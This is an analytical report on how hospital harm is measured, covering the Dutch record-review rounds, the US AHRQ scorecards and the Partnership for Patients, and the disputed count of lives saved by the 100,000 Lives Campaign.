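| 2011/2012 | 4,048 | 5.7% | 1.4% | 2.6% (970) |
| 2015/2016 | 2,846 | not measured | not measured | 3.1% (1,035) |
| 2019 | 2,998 | not measured | not measured | 3.1% (1,018) |

Adverse events of all kinds rose between 2004 and 2008 and then stayed level. Preventable events stayed level and then fell by 30 percent during the programme. The rates in the table are adjusted for differences between patients and for the tendency of patients in the same department to have similar risks. With these adjustments, the fall had a p-value of 0.10, meaning that chance would produce a difference at least this large about one time in ten if the underlying rate had not changed. Without the adjustments, the fall was 45 percent and highly significant.

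Baines and colleagues preferred the corrected figure and said that it was not significant. A later Dutch paper, *Can using the functional resonance analysis method, as an intervention, improve patient safety in hospitals?*, states that the programme led to a significant fall from 2.3 to 1.6 percent. But those rates are uncorrected, and the 2.3 percent dates from 2004, four years before the programme began.

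The estimated rate depends on the correction used. Baines and colleagues' 2013 article adjusted for patients' diagnoses as well, and its preventable rate for 2008 was 1.6 percent. The 2015 article left diagnoses out, and the rate was 2.0 percent. A fall measured from 1.6 percent would have been much smaller, although a starting rate from one model can't simply be combined with a final rate from another.

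The rates for all patients also rest on very few cases, which makes them weak evidence of a national trend. In each round, half the records came from patients who had died, although they make up only about 3 percent of admissions, so the researchers gave each surviving patient's record far more weight. The published totals imply that reviewers found a preventable injury in about 55 of some 2,000 survivors in 2008 and in about 30 of a similar number in 2011/2012. A simple random sample would need more than 7,000 records per round to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall from 2.0 to 1.4 percent.

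The records of patients who died offer firmer evidence. The same arithmetic suggests that, among roughly 2,000 of these patients in each round, the number with a preventable injury fell from about 140 to about 75. Nivel, the Dutch institute for health services research, reported that the share of hospital deaths judged preventable fell from 5.5 to 2.6 percent over the same period. A drop of that size is harder to explain by chance, although starting from 2008 exaggerates the improvement. Measured from 2004, the share fell by a little over a third.

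The kinds of injury that became rarer only partly match what the programme worked on. Preventable harm from surgery fell from 1.6 to 0.7 percent of patients, which fits the checklists and the inspectorate's pressure. Preventable harm from drugs did not fall, although two of the ten themes dealt with medicines, and few hospitals were checking medicines as the programme asked. Diagnostic harm more than halved, although no theme was devoted to it. Among patients aged 80 and over, preventable events fell from 4.4 to 0.9 percent, which accounts for close to half of the total uncorrected fall. Two themes covered frail older patients and deteriorating patients, but hospitals had not fully met the goals for screening frail patients, and a fall of four fifths in four years is larger than most safety programmes could expect.

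The improvement stopped after the programme ended. The Dutch healthcare news site Skipr, in *Daling potentieel vermijdbare sterfte stagneert*, gives 1,035 preventable deaths in 2015/2016 and 1,018 in 2019. It also quotes Cordula Wagner, Nivel's director, who suggested after the fourth round that patients had become more complex and needed closer monitoring. *Monitoring adverse events* (Baartmans, van Schoten and Wagner, 2022) reported that care had injured 14.6 percent of the patients who died in hospital in 2019, a significant rise since the previous round. Nearly all of the rise came from injuries that reviewers considered unpreventable.

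These later rounds are good for comparing deaths between years. The fifth was as close to an identical repeat as the researchers could manage, according to the Tweede Kamer's *Brief van de Minister van Volksgezondheid, Welzijn en Sport* (2022), a minister's letter to the Dutch parliament. But the rounds leave out patients who survived an injury, who are most of the people hospitals harm. In *Derde en zesde landelijke meting naar potentieel vermijdbare schade en sterfte* (2025), Nivel invited specialists to review records for a sixth round, which is under way and also looks at patients who died.

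### When the standard moves

Charles Vincent, who led an early British record review, and René Amalberti of the French health authority think that repeated reviews understate progress. Their paper *Safety in healthcare is a moving target* compares medicine with civil aviation, where what counts as harm stays the same however much aircraft improve. In medicine, better care changes what people count as harm. In the 1980s doctors still regarded infections caught in hospital as unfortunate but inevitable. Once research showed how to prevent them, people began to count them as safety failures. Pressure ulcers, falls and blood clots were later counted too, and in Britain the inquiry into neglect at Mid Staffordshire hospitals added malnutrition, dehydration and delirium.

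If reviewers' standards rise along with everyone else's, a reviewer in 2012 will find harm in a record where a reviewer in 2004 would have found none. Hospitals could then improve steadily and still report the same rate of harm. Vincent and Amalberti therefore found the Dutch fall in preventable events more impressive than its p-value suggests.

The North Carolina study is a good test of this argument because the nurses who reviewed the records read all six years in random order. Any change in their standards during the review would have affected 2002 and 2007 alike, so it cannot explain why the rate stayed flat. Rising standards among the hospital staff who wrote the records still could explain it. If staff in 2007 noted a sore heel that staff in 2002 would have ignored, reviewers would find more harm in the later records however strict they were. This version of the argument is plausible,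 but it concerns documentation rather than the definition of harm.

The Dutch reviewers read each round of records separately, years apart, though most of the doctors and nurses took part in every round. The adverse event rate rose from 4.0 percent in 2004 to 6.0 percent in 2008, which fits Vincent and Amalberti's account, even though a change in procedure should have lowered the count. In 2004 two doctors reviewed each flagged record and discussed their disagreements, which tended to turn up more events, while from 2008 a single doctor reviewed each one. The rise could also be due to fuller records or to sicker patients, since hospitals were treating more of the simple cases without admitting them.

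Rising expectations do not explain the trend in preventable events so well. If they had led reviewers to count more injuries as failures, the preventable share of all adverse events should have grown. In the Dutch figures it shrank from nearly half in 2004 to a third in 2008 and a quarter in 2011/2012. Baines and colleagues also expected a stronger safety culture, if anything, to lead reviewers to call more events preventable.

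The standard may have moved in the opposite direction. The Dutch reviewers called an event preventable when care fell below the level currently expected. If an old man got a pressure ulcer on his heel in 2008 and his record didn't mention anyone checking his skin, a reviewer would probably have called it preventable. If a similar patient got the same kind of ulcer in 2012, but his record contained a risk score and a schedule for turning him, a reviewer might have called it unpreventable. Baines and colleagues list a heel sore "despite adequate preventive measures" among their examples of unpreventable events.

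If the new care had prevented injuries, the total should have fallen along with the preventable count. It went from 6.0 to 5.7 percent, a change well within the range of chance. Fuller records, or the steady widening of what counts as harm that Vincent and Amalberti describe, might have hidden a real fall. Part of the improvement might also have been relabelling. The Dutch figures can't settle this, and the fall in preventable deaths also depends on reviewers' judgement of what was preventable. Reviewers remarked that the electronic records replacing paper during these years sometimes contained less information, which may make a doctor slower to find fault.

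Vincent and Amalberti propose listing specific kinds of harm before a study begins, with an extra category for the rest. They compare "adverse event" to "disease". A country might survey disease in general once to see how large the problem is, but would then track particular diseases.

### One number for every kind of harm

Kaveh Shojania, a Canadian physician and patient safety researcher, has made the same point more forcefully. In 2015 he and Perla Marang-van de Mheen responded to the Dutch results with a commentary, asking in its subtitle whether they showed a real reduction or the end of adverse events as a useful metric. AHRQ PSNet's *Temporal trends in patient safety in the Netherlands* (2015) summarizes the commentary. By 2020 the two had concluded that it was time to give up the overall adverse event rate.

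Their main objection is that the rate adds together dozens of unrelated kinds of injury. Ordering software may stop a doctor from prescribing the wrong dose, but it won't stop a nurse from giving the right drug to the wrong patient, or a patient from falling in the bathroom. Each kind of injury is rare in a sample of a few thousand records, so its count varies enough by chance to hide any effect of a successful measure. Cardiologists count heart attacks and strokes rather than tracking all diseases of the heart and blood vessels with a single number.

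A large reduction in one kind of harm can be hard to detect in the overall rate. In Massachusetts, infections caused 12 percent of adverse events. If a state with that mix of harms halved its hospital infections over six years and changed nothing else, its overall harm would fall by 6 percent, a yearly ratio of 0.99. The hospital teams in North Carolina found the same ratio and could not distinguish it from no change. Their result does not suggest that North Carolina halved its infections, but it would look the same if the state had.

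Even when records are read sooner, the amount of harm found depends on who is looking. Shojania and Marang-van de Mheen discuss a Canadian study in which trained observers watched for injuries on the general medicine wards of five hospitals, usually within 48 hours, and talked to staff as well as reading notes. The share of patients with an adverse event ranged from 9.9 percent at one hospital to 35.8 percent at another. The researchers had rotated the observers between hospitals, which let them compare what different observers found at the same hospital. At the hospital with the lowest rate, some observers found twice as much harm as others. The doctors who then judged the cases agreed only moderately about which ones were preventable.

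This is a strong argument against using the overall rate to rank hospitals or test a single safety measure, but a weaker one against using it to check a national promise. The reformers said errors would be halved, and a fall of that size in all kinds of harm would have shown up in North Carolina. No such fall appeared there, so the measure's insensitivity cannot be the whole explanation.

Shojania and Thomas argued in 2013 that there had been little improvement to find, because few safety measures had been proven to work and hospitals had not widely adopted the ones that had. The US government was spending roughly 60 times as much on its National Institutes of Health as on the agency that funds most patient safety research. Even the war on cancer, with a far larger budget and decades of earlier research behind it, had lowered the overall cancer death rate by only 5 percent since 1950.

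American government scorecards, which count a fixed list of harms, did show large falls in the 2010s. But a hospital that watches only the injuries on its list will miss new kinds, and old ones that nobody thought to include. Shojania and Thomas would keep occasional general reviews for that reason. They also said it would count as progress if the overall rate were the same ten years later but the injuries behind it had changed. Whether it would depends on what the new injuries are and what patients gained from the treatments that caused them. Vincent and Amalberti want researchers to measure the benefits of care alongside its harms, but none of the repeated reviews has done so.

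## National scorecards and the disputed fall of the 2010s

The US government has tracked a fixed list of harms since 2001, when the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) created the Medicare Patient Safety Monitoring System with AHRQ and other federal bodies. The system supplied national rates until AHRQ's *Quality and Safety Review System (QSRS)* replaced it in 2020. By the earlier system's counts, American hospitals became considerably safer in the 2010s, and federal officials gave much of the credit to their own programmes. Critics have disputed whether the programmes deserve that credit, how many lives were saved, and how much of the harm in hospitals the list covers.

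### Twenty-one harms

The monitoring system used medical records that hospitals already sent to CMS for a quality-reporting programme. AHRQ's *Interim Update on 2013 Annual Hospital-Acquired Condition Rate* explains that trained abstractors reviewed 18,000 to 33,000 of these records a year. They followed a set protocol rather than looking for harm in general, as trigger-tool reviewers do. Software then used their entries to determine whether any of 21 kinds of adverse event had occurred, including falls, pressure ulcers, several infections, complications of particular procedures, and reactions to a few drugs.

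Abstractors agreed on 94 to 99 percent of the items they used to identify adverse events. Trigger-tool reviewers agree only moderately, because it is much harder to agree that a sedative caused a patient's confusion than that a record mentions a fall.

Using a fixed list makes the system reliable, but it also means the system misses everything not on the list. Its five drug measures covered digoxin (a heart drug), drugs that lower blood sugar, and three groups of drugs that prevent blood clots. They did not cover opioids, so the overdose of the woman who received ten times her dose of morphine would not have counted as a drug reaction even if it had killed her.

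AHRQ built its National Scorecard on these 21 measures and added seven more. One is a Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) count of infections after 17 kinds of surgery, and the other six are Patient Safety Indicators. About 92 percent of the conditions in the total come from chart review, so the weaknesses of billing codes matter much less here than for the indicators alone. AHRQ reports the result as hospital-acquired conditions per 1,000 discharges. Some patients have more than one condition, so a rate of 121 probably means that fewer than 100 patients in 1,000 had at least one.

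### From conditions to lives saved

The scorecard rate fell from 145 conditions per 1,000 discharges in 2010 to 121 in 2013, a drop of 17 percent. AHRQ estimated that over those three years patients had suffered 1.3 million fewer conditions than they would have at the 2010 rate, that about 50,000 fewer had died, and that the country had saved about $12 billion. The abstractors measured the conditions. AHRQ calculated the deaths and the dollars, and the calculation for drug reactions in 2013 shows how:

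1. AHRQ scaled the sample up to 32.75 million discharges a year, which gave 1,621,000 drug reactions in 2010 and 1,320,000 in 2013.
2. The difference is 301,000 fewer reactions.
3. AHRQ assumed 20 extra deaths per 1,000 reactions, so 301,000 × 0.020 = 6,020 deaths averted.
4. It also assumed an extra cost of $5,000 per reaction, which gives savings of about $1.5 billion.

AHRQ did the same for each type of condition and added up the results.

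| Condition | Cases, 2010 | Cases, 2013 | Assumed deaths per 1,000 cases | Deaths averted, 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure ulcers | 1,320,000 | 1,060,000 | 72 | 18,824 |
| Drug reactions | 1,621,000 | 1,320,000 | 20 | 6,020 |
| Urinary infections from catheters | 400,000 | 290,000 | 23 | 2,563 |
| Central-line infections | 18,000 | 9,200 | 185 | 1,628 |
| All others | 1,398,000 | 1,278,000 | varies | 5,495 |
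| **Total** | **4,757,000** | **3,957,200** | | **34,530** |

The death rates in the fourth column date from 2010 and 2011. Officials took them from published studies, internal reports and expert opinion, and used their own judgement where the studies disagreed or gave no precise answer. AHRQ acknowledged that its estimate of deaths was less precise than its count of conditions.

More than half of the estimated deaths averted in 2013 come from pressure ulcers, and that estimate looks too high. When officials planned the programme in 2011, they assumed that American hospitals caused 250,000 pressure ulcers a year. The abstractors then found 1.32 million, more than five times as many, but AHRQ left the rate of 72 deaths per 1,000 unchanged to keep its estimates consistent from year to year. At that rate, pressure ulcers would have killed about 95,000 patients in 2010, nearly as many as the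 highest estimate in *To Err Is Human* for all medical errors.

The estimate of 72 deaths came mainly from a 2003 study of hospital discharge data, which compared patients who had a pressure ulcer among their diagnosis codes with similar patients who did not. Coders are more likely to record a deep, infected wound than a patch of red skin, so the death rate for coded ulcers is probably too high for the much larger number of ulcers that abstractors found in the charts. The cost figure has the same weakness, because AHRQ based it on patients with the two most severe grades of ulcer.

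The planners' assumptions imply about 18,000 deaths a year from pressure ulcers. If that number is right and the deaths were spread over 1.32 million ulcers, the estimate of deaths averted from 2010 to 2013 falls from 50,000 to about 34,000. Other assumptions would give different estimates, so the 50,000 is best read as a rough guide to scale.

The total of deaths averted also kept growing when the rate stopped falling, because AHRQ compares every year with 2010. AHRQ's *Saving Lives and Saving Money* gives a rate of 121 per 1,000 for both 2013 and 2014, but puts the deaths averted since 2010 at nearly 87,000, about 37,000 more than the total through 2013. The total reached nearly 125,000 with AHRQ's *National Scorecard on Rates of Hospital-Acquired Conditions 2010 to 2015*, which reported a preliminary rate of 115 for 2015.

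### Why 2014 has two rates

In 2018 AHRQ restarted the series from 2014. It kept the same 28 measures (Medical Xpress, *Decline in hospital-acquired conditions continues*, 2018) but updated its methods and included a larger share of hospital inpatients. AHRQ (2018) put the new rate for 2014 at 98, which it later revised to 99.

| Year | Conditions per 1,000 discharges, earlier method | Revised method |
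|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 145 | |
| 2011 | about 142 | |
| 2012 | about 132 | |
| 2013 | 121 | |
| 2014 | 121 | 99 |
| 2015 | 115 (preliminary) | 92 |
| 2016 | | 88 |
| 2017 | | 86 |

The figures for 2011 and 2012 follow from AHRQ's counts of conditions avoided.

The most likely reason for the drop from 121 to 99 is that the added patients were at lower risk. The monitoring data that go back to 2010 cover patients with heart attacks, heart failure, pneumonia or major surgery, and these patients suffer far more of the listed harms than others do. Much of the 41 percent difference between the 2010 figure of 145 and the 2017 figure of 86 comes from the change of method. Joining the two series at 2014 gives a fall of a little more than a quarter over the seven years.

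Infection Control Today's *AHRQ Analysis Finds Hospital-Acquired Conditions Declined By Nearly 1 Million* (2019) reports preliminary claims of 910,000 fewer conditions, 20,500 deaths averted and $7.7 billion saved from 2014 to 2017. That is about 23 deaths averted for every 1,000 conditions avoided, compared with 38 in the earlier period. One reason is that pressure ulcers, which accounted for 40 percent of the deaths averted up to 2013, became more common. AHRQ's *Declines in Hospital-Acquired Conditions* shows that between 2014 and 2017 pressure ulcers rose by 6 percent and surgical infections by 8 percent, while drug reactions fell by 28 percent and infections with *C. difficile*, a bacterium that causes severe diarrhoea, fell by 37 percent.

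CMS set a goal of reducing hospital-acquired conditions by 20 percent between 2014 and 2019. The latest scorecard AHRQ lists ends in 2017, when the fall had reached 13 percent.

### Heart patients first, then the rest

Researchers have also analysed the monitoring system's records directly, which avoids the scaling and the assumed death rates. The first such study, *National Trends in Patient Safety for Four Common Conditions, 2005–2011* (Wang, Eldridge and colleagues, 2014), covered 61,523 Medicare patients. The share of heart attack patients with at least one adverse event fell from 26 to 19.4 percent, and the share of heart failure patients from 17.5 to 14.2 percent, according to Relias Media's *AHRQ study finds drop in heart disease problems*. Rates did not change meaningfully for pneumonia or surgery patients. In The Hospitalist's *Inpatient safety efforts yield mixed results*, Wang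 and colleagues call the lack of across-the-board improvement "disappointing".

Noel Eldridge, a co-author, then led a larger study covering 2010 to 2019. Healthcare Dive reported that it included 244,542 patients in 3,156 hospitals. From 2012 onwards, the study also included a sample of patients with all other conditions. The table's last column shows the study's yearly rates of change, compounded after adjustment for differences between patients and hospitals.

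| Patients | Adverse events per 1,000 discharges | Change | Change after adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart attack | 218 to 139 | −36% | about −43% |
| Heart failure | 168 to 116 | −31% | about −37% |
| Pneumonia | 195 to 119 | −39% | about −43% |
| Major surgery | 204 to 130 | −36% | about −48% |
| All other conditions (2012 to 2019) | 70 to 70 | none | about −19% |

This is the strongest evidence that hospital care became safer in the 2010s. The sample is about a hundred times as large as the North Carolina one, the abstractors used essentially the same questions throughout, and all four main groups improved by about a third or more. Pneumonia and surgical patients, who had seen no gain up to 2011, gained as much as heart patients.

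The last row is harder to interpret. It represents 22 percent of the sample but most hospital patients, and their rate fell only after the researchers adjusted it. Adjustment helps if patients were sicker in 2019 than in 2012, because a steady rate among sicker patients means better care. There is some sign that they were. PSQH's *Researchers Find Decreased In-Hospital Adverse Events from 2010 to 2019* reports that deaths in hospital in this group rose from 1.2 percent in 2012 to 2.2 percent in 2016, and stood at 1.7 percent in 2019. But if hospitals had only become more thorough in recording the diagnoses used for the adjustment, patients would look sicker on paper and the adjusted rate would fall without any change in care. The 19 percent fall is therefore less certain than the falls in the other rows, which appear before adjustment.

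According to Healthcare Dive, an editorial in the same issue of the journal argued that adverse events "remain unacceptably frequent" and that researchers should ask how close the rates are to zero, since a comparison with 2010 sets a low standard. The editorial also pointed out that no group's rate had fallen by half. That is a fair test, since *To Err Is Human* set a goal of halving errors in five years, and these hospitals had nine years.

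The editorial also objected that the study had probably underestimated drug reactions, because the monitoring system covers so few drugs. This affects the estimated level of harm more clearly than its trend. If hospitals cause the same number of uncounted reactions every year, a fall in counted reactions still means that the total fell. The fall would be misleading if doctors had switched patients from monitored drugs to others, or if hospitals had focused their efforts on the monitored drugs.

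### The Partnership for Patients

In 2011 the US health department launched the Partnership for Patients, led by CMS, to cut preventable harm in hospitals by 40 percent and readmissions by 20 percent. CMS paid 26 contractors, known as hospital engagement networks, to teach hospitals proven safety practices and help them share results. More than 3,700 hospitals joined, which accounted for 80 percent of the country's acute care discharges. Officials estimated that 44 percent of harm was preventable, so the 40 percent goal amounted to a fall of about 17.6 percent in all hospital-acquired conditions. The 17 percent fall by 2013 nearly met that goal a year before the deadline.

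In a 2014 article in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, Peter Pronovost, a Johns Hopkins physician known for his work on central-line infections, and Ashish Jha, a health policy researcher at Harvard, challenged the claim that the Partnership had caused that fall. They argued that the government had used a weak design to judge the programme, comparing hospitals before and after without a comparison group to show what would have happened otherwise. A background trend could produce the same numbers, and the safety of heart patients had been improving since at least 2005, six years before the Partnership began.

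Patrick Conway, then chief medical officer of CMS, and his colleagues defended the programme. The best evidence on their side is the timing. The contractors worked with hospitals from 2012 to 2014, and the national rate fell by 2 percent in 2011, 7 percent in 2012 and 9 percent in 2013. Pneumonia and surgical patients also began to improve at about this time. But the rate did not fall in 2014, when the contractors were still at work.

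Other policies could also explain the timing. Medicare was changing how it paid hospitals, other insurers were doing the same, and the government was publishing results for individual hospitals and paying separate organizations to give them technical help. In its 2014 update, AHRQ listed these as likely causes alongside the Partnership, but said the reasons for the progress were "not fully understood". It left an independent evaluator to determine how much the Partnership had contributed.

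The Partnership's size made it hard to evaluate by comparing participating hospitals with the others. Only a fifth of discharges came from hospitals outside it, and those hospitals had not stayed out by chance. They also faced the same payment changes and could read the same guidelines, so they might have improved for the same reasons as the participants or by copying them. If both groups improved equally, the Partnership might have achieved nothing or it might have helped everyone. CMS could have avoided this problem by enrolling hospitals at different times, in random order, and comparing those that had started with those still waiting. Enrolling them all at once may have helped more patients sooner, but it made it much harder to find out what worked.

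### Penalties and codes

Medicare stopped paying extra for certain hospital-acquired conditions in October 2008, before the Partnership existed. The list now has 14 conditions, including hip fractures from falls and infections from catheters. A second policy, in effect since October 2014, scores hospitals on five kinds of infection and a composite of Patient Safety Indicators, and cuts Medicare inpatient payments to the worst-scoring quarter by 1 percent. Because the policy ranks hospitals against each other, about a quarter have their payments cut every year, even if every hospital improves.

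The first policy covered some infections and not others, which gave researchers a natural comparison. *Effect of Nonpayment for Preventable Infections in U.S. Hospitals* (Lee et al., 2012) compared central-line infections and urinary infections from catheters, for which Medicare had stopped paying extra, with pneumonia in patients on ventilators, for which it had not. The study used infection rates that hospitals reported to the CDC for surveillance, so changes in billing could not affect the result. Infections were already falling before October 2008 and kept falling at about the same pace afterwards, and the study found no sign that the policy had made a difference. Someone who looked only at the penalized infections, before and after, would have seen a fall and might have credited the policy with it.

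The money at stake may have been too small to matter. Medicare withheld only the extra payment for the complication, and only if the code for it appeared on the bill. The HHS Office of Inspector General's *Adverse Events in Hospitals* (2022) covered 770 Medicare patients from October 2018 and found five harms on the 2008 policy's list, but hospitals had put the code that Medicare looks for on the claim for only one of them. They had coded two urinary infections with a vaguer diagnosis that does not trigger the policy. Five cases are too few to give a rate, and the report did not claim that hospitals had done this deliberately. Still, the cases suggest how a penalty that depends on billing codes can appear to reduce hospital-acquired conditions when hospitals have only become less specific in their coding.

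AHRQ was aware of this risk. Hospitals had become more careful about marking which conditions a patient already had on arrival, and that alone can lower a rate calculated from billing data. The agency argued that this change in coding could not affect the 92 percent of conditions that abstractors counted from charts. That is correct, but a payment rule can also change what staff write in the charts. Suppose an old man arrives from a nursing home with a sore on his heel. In 2005 nobody looks at his heels until the third day, and the sore seems to have developed in the hospital. By 2012 the hospital loses money on such sores, so a nurse checks his skin on arrival and records the sore. The chart is now more accurate and the hospital's count of pressure ulcers falls by one, although the man is no better off. Nobody knows how much of the 20 percent fall in pressure ulcers between 2010 and 2013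 came about this way.

### Harm outside the lists

On the scorecards, hospital harm fell by more than a quarter between 2010 and 2017, but in the Inspector General's samples of Medicare patients, the share who suffered any harm barely changed between 2008 and 2018. Much of the difference comes from what each source counts.

The payment lists are the extreme case of limited coverage. The HHS Office of Inspector General found that only 5 percent of the harms in its 2018 sample were on the list for the 1 percent penalty, and only 2 percent were on the older list. The criteria are narrow even for the harms the lists name. The penalty programme counts surgical infections only after colon surgery and abdominal hysterectomy, so one patient's infection after back surgery did not qualify. Among orthopaedic operations, the older list covers infections only after those on the spine, neck, shoulder or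 elbow, so it left out a patient whose infection followed hip surgery. The Inspector General recommended that CMS broaden both lists, and CMS agreed.

The scorecard's list is much longer, but it also omits many harms. Medication caused 43 percent of the harms the Inspector General's reviewers found, often delirium or another change in mental state. The scorecard would count such a case as a drug reaction only if one of the listed drugs was responsible.

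A rough calculation shows how both sets of figures can be right. The Inspector General's reviewers found 299 harms in 834 hospital stays, or about 360 per 1,000. Suppose the rate in an earlier year was also 360, and 100 of those harms were of kinds on the scorecard. If the listed harms then fell by 27 percent and nothing else changed, the total would drop to 333, a fall of 7.5 percent. If the share of patients harmed fell in proportion, it would go from 27 percent to about 25 percent, which is what the two reviews reported. The match is partly luck, because the 100 is a guess and both reviews are imprecise. But a real and substantial fall in listed harms would be very hard to detect in a sample of 800 patients.

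This explanation assumes that the unlisted harms stayed the same. They could have fallen if staff who learned to check for pressure ulcers also became better at noticing confused patients, or risen if nurses had less time for unmeasured problems. The Inspector General's samples are too small to show which happened.

The system that replaced the monitoring system in 2020 covers more than 40 types of adverse event, but it still looks only for events on a list. Abstractors answer factual questions about each record, and software applies fixed rules to the answers (AHRQ, *QSRS 2020–2024 Sampling Design and Weighting Methodology*). According to AHRQ's *Patient Safety Learning Labs Advance Research and Practice* (2025), the rate among Medicare patients fell from 83.1 adverse events per 1,000 discharges in 2021 to 59.4 in 2023, and the share of patients with at least one fell from 7.1 to 5.2 percent.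 A fall of more than a quarter in two years is very fast, but it is measured from a pandemic year.

The 7.1 percent is less than a third of the 25 percent that the Inspector General found among Medicare patients in 2018. The two agencies defined harm differently, and the Inspector General's reviewers could count any injury they recognized, so the gap does not mean that hospitals prevented two thirds of all harm in three years, during a pandemic.

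## The 100,000 Lives Campaign and its count of lives saved

The 100,000 Lives Campaign was a private forerunner of the Partnership for Patients. In December 2004 Donald Berwick announced that his Institute for Healthcare Improvement (IHI) would help American hospitals avoid 100,000 deaths in 18 months. On the deadline, June 14, 2006, he announced that they had avoided about 122,300 deaths. According to IHI's *100,000 Lives Campaign*, written ten years later, Berwick and the campaign's manager, Joseph McCannon, then took its lessons to CMS and the Partnership. The campaign drew thousands of hospitals into safety work, but the 122,300 figure does not measure what they achieved, and nearly three quarters of it comes from one disputed adjustment.

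### Six measures and a low bar

IHI invited every hospital in the country to join, and about 3,100 did. Together they had roughly 75 percent of the country's hospital beds. Enrolment was simple, and a hospital had to commit to only one of six measures. Infection Control Today's *IHI Announces Number of Lives Saved Through Campaign* (2006) gives the number of hospitals that signed up for each measure.

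| Measure | Hospitals |
|---|---|
| Give heart attack patients proven treatments, such as aspirin and beta-blockers | 2,288 |
| Keep an accurate list of each patient's medicines and check it when the patient moves | 2,185 |
| Prevent surgical infections, for example by giving antibiotics on time | 2,133 |
| Prevent pneumonia in patients on ventilators, with a bundle of four steps | 1,982 |
| Prevent central-line infections, with a bundle of five steps | 1,925 |
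| Send a rapid response team to any patient who is getting worse | 1,781 |

About a third of the hospitals said they were carrying out all six of the campaign's interventions, according to *'100,000 Lives' campaign hits its target ahead of deadline* (2006), and more than half had committed to at least three.

Some of the changes were simple. One way to help prevent ventilator pneumonia is to raise the head of the bed to between 30 and 45 degrees. Nurses at Contra Costa Regional Medical Center in California were unsure what 30 degrees looked like, so they measured it and marked it on the wall behind the bed with red tape, which cost $3. Anyone who could see the tape knew the bed was too low, and the hospital used a poster to ask families to speak up if they saw it. The hospital reported that pneumonia among patients who spent at least two days on a ventilator fell from about 20 percent to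 1.8 percent.

IHI offered hospitals free guides and conference calls. More than 50 regional field offices, many of them run by state hospital associations, provided local help, and nearly 100 hospitals that had done well with a measure coached others.

In return, IHI asked hospitals for their monthly deaths and discharges. An early plan printed in *The Hospitalist* also included measuring changes in care, but IHI never required hospitals to report them. McCannon, Schall and colleagues acknowledged in *Saving 100 000 lives in US hospitals* (2006) that the campaign could therefore give only limited information about individual hospitals. IHI knew that 1,982 hospitals had promised to prevent ventilator pneumonia, but not how many patients' beds they had raised at the head, one of the steps for preventing it.

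### From monthly deaths to lives saved

McCannon and colleagues defined a life saved as a patient who survived a hospital stay but would have died with the care the hospital gave in 2004. Nobody can identify such patients, so IHI estimated their number by subtraction.

1. Baseline: IHI took each hospital's deaths and discharges for every month of 2004.
2. Expected deaths: it worked out how many patients would have died in each month of the campaign at the 2004 rate. It compared January with January, so that winter flu would not distort the result.
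3. Case mix: three outside firms estimated from administrative data how much the national risk of death had changed since 2004 because patients were more or less ill. IHI adjusted the expected deaths to match.
4. Observed deaths: it subtracted the deaths that hospitals reported.
5. Missing data: about 14 percent of the hospitals sent no death figures, and IHI credited them with half the improvement of the others. It also projected the results of reporting hospitals over months for which they had sent nothing.

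O'Reilly (2006) reported in *Hospitals beat "100,000 Lives" goal by 22,300* that the firms' adjustments gave totals from 115,000 to 149,000. The published total of 122,300 was probably the middle one of three estimates, since it is not halfway between those limits. Without the case-mix adjustment, the total was about 33,000.

### A hospital that changes nothing

Hospital death rates were falling long before the campaign. The article *How Do You Know Which Health Care Effectiveness Research You Can Trust?* reports that the national rate fell from 2.72 deaths per 100 discharges in 1993 to 2.13 in 2004, an average of about 0.05 a year.

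Suppose a hospital discharges 10,000 patients a year and had a death rate of 2.10 percent in 2004. It joins the campaign but does nothing differently, and its death rate keeps falling by 0.05 percentage points a year for the same reasons as before.

| Period | Discharges | Expected deaths | Actual deaths | "Lives saved" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 10,000 | 210 | 205 | 5 |
| First half of 2006 | 5,000 | 105 | 100 | 5 |
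| Whole campaign | 15,000 | 315 | 305 | 10 |
| Whole campaign, with patients rated 10% more likely to die | 15,000 | about 347 | 305 | about 42 |

Three thousand such hospitals would together report 30,000 lives saved before any adjustment for case mix, close to IHI's 33,000. The average campaign hospital was probably a little smaller than this one, but the background trend could still account for most of the unadjusted fall in deaths.

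The 10 percent in the last row comes from IHI's totals. The adjustment added about 89,000 to the count of lives saved over a period in which the campaign's hospitals would have expected roughly 900,000 deaths, so it must have raised expected deaths by about a tenth. With that adjustment, the 3,000 idle hospitals would report about 125,000 lives saved.

If patients had become that much sicker, the hospital in the example would deserve some credit, because it would have needed to give better care to keep its death rate falling at the same pace. The estimate of 122,300 lives saved therefore depends on whether patients in 2005 and 2006 were sick enough on arrival to be about a tenth more likely to die than patients in 2004.

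### Wachter and Pronovost's objections

Robert Wachter and Peter Pronovost published a critique of the campaign in the Joint Commission's journal in November 2006. Berwick, Hackbarth and McCannon (2006) replied for IHI in the same issue. They welcomed the inquiry and disagreed with unnamed people who had tried to talk the two critics out of publishing.

Both sides agreed that the campaign had been effective at mobilizing hospitals. Wachter and Pronovost wrote that no similar campaign in recent memory had been as successful in promoting action, and they admired how IHI had run it. Berwick and colleagues called Pronovost's own project on intensive care in Michigan "brilliantly successful". Both sides also accepted that the count could not show how many deaths the campaign itself had prevented. But Wachter and Pronovost thought almost everyone had believed that it did, and they blamed IHI for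 much of the confusion.

IHI's wording varied. The definition by McCannon and colleagues compares a hospital's care with its care in 2004 and does not mention a cause. *The 100,000 lives campaign*, the campaign's journal article, counts patients who would have died "absent the changes achieved during the campaign". According to the June 2006 announcement, enrolled hospitals had "collectively prevented" the deaths, and in it the head of CMS praised a campaign that "resulted in" 122,300 saved lives. Berwick and colleagues wrote that they had usually stated the uncertainty and could not control the press. Wachter and Pronovost reread the press release and found little in it that would have warned an ordinary reader. They had also heard hospital executives and medical school deans boast of their own institutions' "lives saved", although IHI had advised against calculating the figure for single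 hospitals.

The disagreement about the background trend was partly about what the number was for. Berwick and colleagues said they had deliberately included existing improvement, because hospitals were already working to save lives and the campaign wanted to count all of that work. Wachter and Pronovost compared this to testing a flu drug at the end of the flu season and reporting the fall in cases. They added that being open about the method did not make it valid. Their objection is hard to answer, because "saved" implies that someone's actions prevented the deaths.

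The dispute over case mix was about how much sicker patients had become. Wachter and Pronovost wrote that they knew of no precedent for such a large change in severity of illness over such a short time. Severity tends to change very gradually unless a hospital opens a new service, such as heart surgery. Berwick and colleagues admitted that risk adjustment is inexact and that administrative data can be flawed, but thought three independent estimates were good enough for their purposes. If the three firms that made the estimates all relied on the same kind of data, however, they could have made the same error. For example, if hospitals had begun to record more diagnoses per patient, patients would have looked sicker in all three estimates.

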